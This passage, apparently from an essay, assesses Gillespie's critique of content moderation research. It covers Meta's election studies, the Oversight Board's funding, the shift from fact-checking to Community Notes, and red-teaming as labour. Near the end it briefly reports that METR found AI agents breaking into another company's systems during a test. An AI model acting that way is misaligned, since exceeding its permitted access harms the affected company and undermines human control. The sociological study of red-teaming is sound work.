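The episode can be explained without assuming bad faith. Meta had good reason to suppress false claims about an election, whatever experiments were running. But the company had no duty to register changes to the product under study, even though the academics had publicly registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. The critics also depended on Meta, which supplied their dataset under a data-sharing agreement and has not updated it since 2022.

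The political scientist Kevin Munger sees problems beyond Meta's conduct. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (2024), he calls the studies the pinnacle of social science research on social media but argues that they expose its limits. They produced precise estimates that are hard to apply to anything else. In an earlier post, *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, he called the experiments "simply beautiful" but pointed out that nobody can repeat them, because the Facebook and Instagram of 2020 no longer exist. Since even the platforms don't understand their own effects, he wants governments to regulate without waiting for proof. If he is right, complete independence from Meta would have removed only some of the studies' weaknesses.

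### Researchers and practitioners

Two smaller studies complicate the idea that distance from the industry leads researchers to ask critical questions and closeness leads them to ask administrative ones. Knittel and Menking, who both have roles at the Trust & Safety Foundation, reviewed 75 academic works on online harassment and cyberbullying from communication research and the study of human–computer interaction. They found that the works focused heavily on harms and on ways to identify and prevent bad content, much as Gillespie complained. The emphasis on detection is better evidence for his complaint than the focus on harms, which partly reflects the search, since works filed under "harassment" are bound to be about a harm.

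Yet these scholars had little contact with the companies. No work in the review analyzed posts that moderators had removed, and Knittel and Menking saw no sign that the researchers had consulted trust and safety professionals when designing their tools. Researchers can evidently come to focus on detection without working closely with the people who run it. That seems to support capture without access, but Knittel and Menking also found that researchers took their definitions from their own disciplines and tended to portray users and platforms as opponents. Both findings would be surprising if the researchers had absorbed the companies' point of view. Knittel and Menking did not check who had industry funding, so their review can't settle the matter. They recommended more collaboration with professionals, whose daily work the literature hardly described.

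Lindsay Blackwell's *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) shows the practical work such collaboration can produce. Blackwell held six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 people who worked on moderation at technology companies, universities and non-profit organisations. The participants listed the obstacles to moderating well at scale, mapped the current process, redesigned it as if they had a magic wand, and sorted their ideas by what was feasible in one, five or ten years.

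Participants still gave structural answers. They blamed a "growth at all costs" business model, leaders who preferred new products to fixing old ones, and a reliance on cheap outsourced labour. Blackwell concluded that the pursuit of growth and novelty undermines good governance, and saw solidarity among workers as a remedy. She had worked for Facebook and Twitter, and by the time of publication ran trust and safety operations at Mozilla, so anyone counting industry ties would place her well inside the industry.

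Blackwell, however, recruited many industry participants through existing relationships, and most took part anonymously because they could have lost their jobs for speaking openly. Her access depended on employees' trust, whereas Meta's election study had depended on the company's permission. The sample was mostly Western, white and highly educated, and the lowest-paid outsourced reviewers were largely missing, so the workshops don't represent the whole workforce. But they show that working with practitioners doesn't always mean accepting their employers' account of the problem.

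Gillespie's best-supported claim is about access. Meta decided which experiments the academics could run and which data they could use. His claim that closeness to companies changes researchers' questions has partial support, from a correlation between industry ties and research topics that could have arisen in several ways. None of these studies tests whether money and attention have moved from sociology to measurement, or whether researchers without ties have also taken on the companies' questions. If Gillespie is right, some of them have. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use researchers without ties as their independent comparison group, so their comparison would then understate the industry's influence.

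## Studying why moderation exists, and the same approach applied to AI testing

Gillespie suggests that researchers start from the fact that content moderation exists, rather than from the companies' questions. They can then ask how its existence distributes power over public life, whether or not anyone does it well.

Gillespie borrowed the phrase "the fact of" from the American philosopher Stanley Cavell. In "The Fact of Television" (1982), Cavell was puzzled that television had taken over so much of ordinary life while intellectuals had so little to say about it. He asked what kind of thing television was and why educated people feared it, rather than sorting good programmes from bad ones. He thought that people monitor television, much as a guard watches a bank of screens, and that they fear the monitoring might reveal that the world is becoming uninhabitable.

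The media scholar Thomas Streeter took up the idea in *Selling the Air* (1996), a critical history of American broadcasting policy. Streeter asked how television became commercial. Radio waves aren't naturally divided into channels that a company can own, so legislators, regulators and corporations had to create something that could be bought and sold, and then maintain it. People can argue over whether a programme is too violent without changing any of this.

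Gillespie says he owes more to Streeter than to Cavell, and his commentary reflects this. It is about how institutions are made and has almost nothing on what it is like to use a moderated platform, a question closer to what Cavell would have asked.

### What both sides of the argument need

Gillespie imagines a judge in Texas who wants platforms to moderate less and a feminist activist, harassed by misogynist trolls, who wants them to moderate more. They disagree about nearly everything, but both need some moderation, and so both need a system for writing rules, applying them and dealing with complaints.

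A real Texas law illustrates the point even better. It was meant to reduce moderation, and it forbids the largest platforms to remove posts because of the viewpoint they express. But it also requires those platforms to publish their rules, take complaints and hear appeals, which would have added to their moderation procedures. A federal appeals court upheld the law in September 2022, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2024.

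The example doesn't show that the apparatus has to belong to a company. Volunteers or a public body could run it, or users could choose their own filters. Gillespie would agree, since he objects that problem-solvers assume moderation "must exist in the way that it does". Few people want no moderation at all for long after seeing an unfiltered inbox, but the example doesn't cover those who do.

Gillespie thinks the moderation apparatus matters well beyond its decisions. Silicon Valley has assembled an enormous labour force for work that hardly existed before. Some users leave for sites with different rules, which divides political debate in a new way. The companies' cultural power has grown and changed, and long-standing theories of regulation are changing to deal with them. American firms extend American influence over other countries "under the guise of care", and the dispute over platforms'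 responsibility has quietly changed what people mean by "media". Gillespie calls the technology, together with the labour, institutions and laws around it, a "sociotechnical ensemble".

He asserts these effects rather than demonstrating them, and some are much easier to check than others. Payroll records would show how many reviewers there are, but it is harder to tell how far moderation drives people to alternative sites, or how separate those sites are. Gowder's chapter *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point* (2023) recalls that Parler, a right-wing "free speech" platform, lost its Amazon hosting and its place in Apple's and Google's app stores around the time of the Capitol attack. Parler's users had left Facebook's rules behind, but their new site was still subject to the rules of other large technology companies.

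Gillespie proposes choosing what to study by asking what would still matter if every social media platform disappeared. The accuracy of a hate-speech detector would no longer matter, because the detector would have nothing to scan. A government agency set up to supervise platforms would still matter, as would the legal categories it uses and the people who learned to make a living judging other people's posts.

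This test is a good way to direct attention, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of research as cleanly as Gillespie needs, because some questions about performance pass it. For example, how badly Facebook moderated in Myanmar would still matter a great deal if the platform vanished tomorrow.

### Will the arrangements outlast the companies?

Gillespie claims that these arrangements "will almost surely outlast the platform companies themselves". In support, he cites the historian Adrian Johns, who argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that printers, booksellers and others had to make print trustworthy, and that later generations gave the credit to the press. Gillespie expects people to make the same mistake about social media, crediting the technology with what the institutions around it did.

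Two of his own examples, Meta's Oversight Board and the fact-checking partnerships, provide some evidence of how accurate the prediction has been. Facebook conceived the Board in 2018, modeled on the United States Supreme Court, and it issued its first decisions in January 2021. Its rulings on individual cases bind the company, but its policy advice does not. Gillespie thought the Board only looked like a partner. He described it as Facebook "extruding out a part of itself so as to partner with it", and suggested that other companies might copy the model.

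Gowder offers "a qualified defense", based mainly on the case of Donald Trump. In 2020 Facebook left up a post that Gowder reads as a direct threat to shoot protesters. After the Capitol attack it suspended Trump indefinitely. Gowder considers the suspension necessary but inconsistent with how the company had applied its rules until then. The Board upheld the suspension but refused to let it remain indefinite, and told Facebook to reassess the danger after a set time. That made an emergency measure more like a rule the company could follow in the next emergency.

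Gowder contrasts this with "shock and exception", a pattern that Mike Ananny and Gillespie described in 2017. A scandal breaks, and the company makes an exception to get past it without changing its governance. If Gowder is right, the Board can address a problem that Gillespie helped to identify.

Gowder has serious reservations about the Board, though. It can hear very few cases. Its members belong to an elite and represent regions as large as continents, so they bring little local knowledge. It is also unclear who could punish Meta for disobeying the Board. Meta had put almost $300 million into a trust for the Board, and Gowder thought this would keep the Board reasonably independent "at least until the trust money runs out".

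In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's budget significantly and was referring fewer cases to it. Under one option, the Board's trust would break with Meta and set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

The following month Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, announced enough funding to keep the Board running through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put the sum at $13 million. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reported that in 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years, so the new funding is less than half of what it had promised for a single year.

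The Oversight Board still criticises Meta, which pays for it. In a statement on 20 October 2026, the Board complained of "recurring enforcement failures" around elections, including the removal of an Instagram account belonging to the American protest movement No Kings and restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Such criticism is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Board is merely a part of Facebook. But the statement also shows how little the Board can compel Meta to do. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to measure how well its election work performed and share the results, but Meta still has no public metrics for this. MediaPost reports that Meta implemented about 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, though that figure counts small clarifications and major reforms equally.

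Carozza, who co-chairs the Board, writes that other companies "have not yet embraced" this level of scrutiny. He wants to share the Board's lessons with AI developers. The Board might therefore continue after its tie to Meta ends, but it would need another source of funding.

### The fact-checkers and the moderators

Gillespie asked who funds and defines the work of the platforms' partners, and what pressure that puts on them. For fact-checkers, Meta was a large part of the answer. Under a programme it launched in 2016, outside organisations rated doubtful posts and Meta decided what to do about them, such as showing them to fewer people. LatamChequea (2026), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, recounts that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Community Notes, a system modelled on the one at X, would replace the programme in the United States. Volunteers write the notes,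 and Meta displays a note only if users who normally disagree with each other find it helpful.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Fact-checking continues there during the test, and the public can't yet see the notes, but Meta raised the possibility of phasing fact-checking out when it announced the test. On 10 September the Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat the notes as a replacement for fact-checking, partly because they often rely on fact-checkers' work. The 14 organisations in the region that take part in Meta's fact-checking programme have the most to lose if it ends. LatamChequea has 47 members, so most of them already work without the programme.

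*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the output of Community Notes and fact-checking. Meta counted more than 50,000 published notes after a year and a half in the United States. In the European Union, where fact-checking continues, it attached fact-check labels to about 49 million pieces of content in 2025 alone. These figures don't measure the same thing, because Meta's software copies a fact-checker's label onto duplicates of a false claim, while every copy of a post needs its own note. But that difference is what matters to a user who sees one of the copies. Notes also don't reduce a post's distribution, whereas a "false" rating did.

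Meta's staff were as vulnerable as its partners. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, places the trust and safety profession's high point in 2021 and 2022, when it gained a non-profit for "integrity workers" and held its first big conferences. Mass layoffs followed almost immediately. After the 2024 election, Meta loosened its hate speech policies and replaced human-led assessments with AI ones, and its share price reached a record soon afterwards. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) describes the company as "systematically dismantling" much of its moderation infrastructure and giving the work to AI and users.

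So far, events have happened in the opposite order to Gillespie's prediction. Meta and Google are still in business and Twitter survives as X, while several of the arrangements built around them have shrunk or closed. Gillespie was writing about the long run and gave no date, so this doesn't refute him, but it does make "almost surely" look overconfident, at least for the arrangements that a platform pays for, because a chief executive can end them with an announcement.

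Law gives the prediction better support. In a second article, *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, Jackson (2025) discusses a paper by law professors Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman, who expect trust and safety to survive as a compliance profession, serving laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act and buying its tools from specialist vendors. They worry that companies will replace action with paperwork. Jackson is not convinced that compliance caused the field's decline, and points to companies that no longer seem to fear consequences. Whatever the cause, European law would still apply if Zuckerberg closed a department. The record would much better support a narrower prediction, that the parts of the apparatus governments require will outlast the parts companies volunteer.

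The retreat also supports the argument about the judge and the activist. Meta promised more speech and fewer mistakes, but to moderate less it still had to build a system with 1.4 million registered contributors, a procedure for finding agreement among them and rules on what their notes can do.

The closure of the American programme is probably the best reason for researchers to take Gillespie's advice seriously. A researcher who had spent years making fact-check labels more persuasive saw them dropped for reasons that had little to do with how well they worked, and would have benefited from asking early on who could shut the programme down. But the gap between thousands of notes and millions of labels counts against his suggestion that how well moderation works may matter less than the fact that it exists, because both systems are moderation and they give users very different amounts of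 information.

### From moderators to red-teamers

In December 2024, Gillespie and three Microsoft colleagues, Ryland Shaw, Mary Gray and Jina Suh, applied the approach to AI red-teaming, the practice of testing a model by acting as an adversary who tries to make it misbehave. The American military used the term in Cold War exercises in which some of its own people played the Soviets, and people in computer security later adopted it. In the first version of the paper, they called red-teaming a sociotechnical "system". The revised version is titled *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024).

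By then AI companies were citing red-teaming as proof that they acted responsibly, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, had made it part of a plan for federal oversight. The public knew little about who did the work or what they looked for. The four researchers saw the history of content moderation repeating itself in red-teaming. They based the paper on their earlier studies and other people's research, with no new data and no inside information from Microsoft.

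They begin with value judgments. AI companies readily admit that their models will produce harmful content but seldom explain how they decide what is harmful. OpenAI described starting from a hypothesis about which areas were riskiest and adjusting along the way. Early social media companies also relied on their employees' instincts, with the rule of thumb "Feel bad? Take it down". Those employees were not much like the users, and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. AI and social media companies also forbid similar material, from hate speech and graphic violence to self-harm.

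The paper also compares red-teaming labour with the history of content moderation. Some red-teamers are salaried employees, who have job security but may not be free to refuse an assignment or talk about it. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, mostly from trust and safety and from cybersecurity. Anthropic hired several hundred untrained online workers for one early project, and more than 2,000 volunteers tested models at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023. Companies sometimes offer outside experts prestige or free access instead of money. The researchers also see red-teaming work moving to contractors, often overseas, as moderation did, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for the workers' conditions.

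Gillespie and colleagues rely on comparisons with content moderators to discuss the psychological strain of red-teaming, because there was little direct research on red-teamers. Doctors have diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in content moderators, and one study found that red-teamers face similar difficulties. Red-teamers also have to think like harassers and get the AI system to produce harmful material, whereas moderators review what other people have made. The paper links this to "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own ethical code. It also criticises organisers who called an event safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists, since people can need help without asking for it.

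The paper says little about the limits of the comparison with moderation. A moderator's decision directly affects the person who posted something, and that person can complain. Red-teamers only advise a developer, who may ignore their findings, and users never learn of them. That makes outside scrutiny harder, which strengthens the case for studying red-teaming. It also leaves research on appeals and users' rights, a large part of the moderation literature, with no obvious counterpart in red-teaming.

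### Does the paper follow the essay's advice?

In some ways the red-teaming paper follows the 2023 commentary closely. It asks researchers to study red-teaming as an institution, "rather than focus exclusively on implementing and improving it". It calls for a network of scholars to mount "an empirical and coordinated challenge" to the practice and the forms of labour behind it. The four researchers also regret that the many excellent scholars who questioned the logic of content moderation were not more coordinated, because they might then have changed more.

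Yet the paper also claims to be useful, saying that a sociological perspective can guide "the responsible and effective use of red teams" and that studying how red-teamers reach their judgments is necessary for improving the results. It calls for research on which forms of support protect workers' mental health. It also urges researchers to "gear up just as quickly" as the industry, although the commentary had warned against the fallacy of urgency. These positions are hard to reconcile with standing aside, but much easier to reconcile with the milder version of Gillespie's advice, which lets scholars solve a problem once they have defined it themselves, since AI companies were not, on the whole, asking sociologists whether their testers were being exploited.

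Shaw, Suh and Gray, but not Gillespie, helped to organise a workshop in November 2024 that went further towards collaboration. The other organisers included Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming efforts at OpenAI, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*). The plan was for participants to try red-teaming themselves, then draft either a research agenda or a toolkit for practitioners. The workshop might look like the kind of joint event criticised in the 2023 commentary, but its plan gave a central place to labour, a subject Gillespie had said such events overshadow. Non-disclosure agreements also make red-teaming difficult to study without insiders' help.

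The paper is weakest on which dangers deserve attention. Gillespie and colleagues write that plenty of red-teaming is "more concerned with ungrounded, existential risks than with current, tangible concerns", but they don't say how many efforts they looked at. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported on AI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test, so at least some fears about losing control of AI are now supported by a tangible case. A break-in is not an existential catastrophe, and bias and harassment are no less important than before. But the contrast between speculative and current risks is less convincing now, and it seems inconsistent with how Gillespie and colleagues ask others to explain how they decide what counts as harm.

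The researchers also say it is wrong to think that machines will soon take over the work. They find it "difficult to believe" that anyone could fully automate judgments on such contentious and changing matters. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) divide the work between people and software differently. They think much of what passes for red-teaming is routine testing that software can do, while the critical thinking, such as asking whether a system should exist, needs people from several professions.

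Moderation, the paper's point of comparison, has moved quickly towards automation. Mündges cites a finding by the publication Indicator that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible Community Notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, though people still rated those notes before they appeared. The Oversight Board thought that human review should have protected the No Kings account. These cases are compatible with the view that some human judgment will remain, but they give little reason to expect that the labour force will.

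Gillespie and colleagues partly protect their argument by adding that people are doing the work now, whatever happens later. That is a good reason to study today's red-teamers and look after them. If machines do take over most of the testing, it will matter more whose values the testing reflects, because the few people who instruct the machines will make choices that hundreds of testers used to share.
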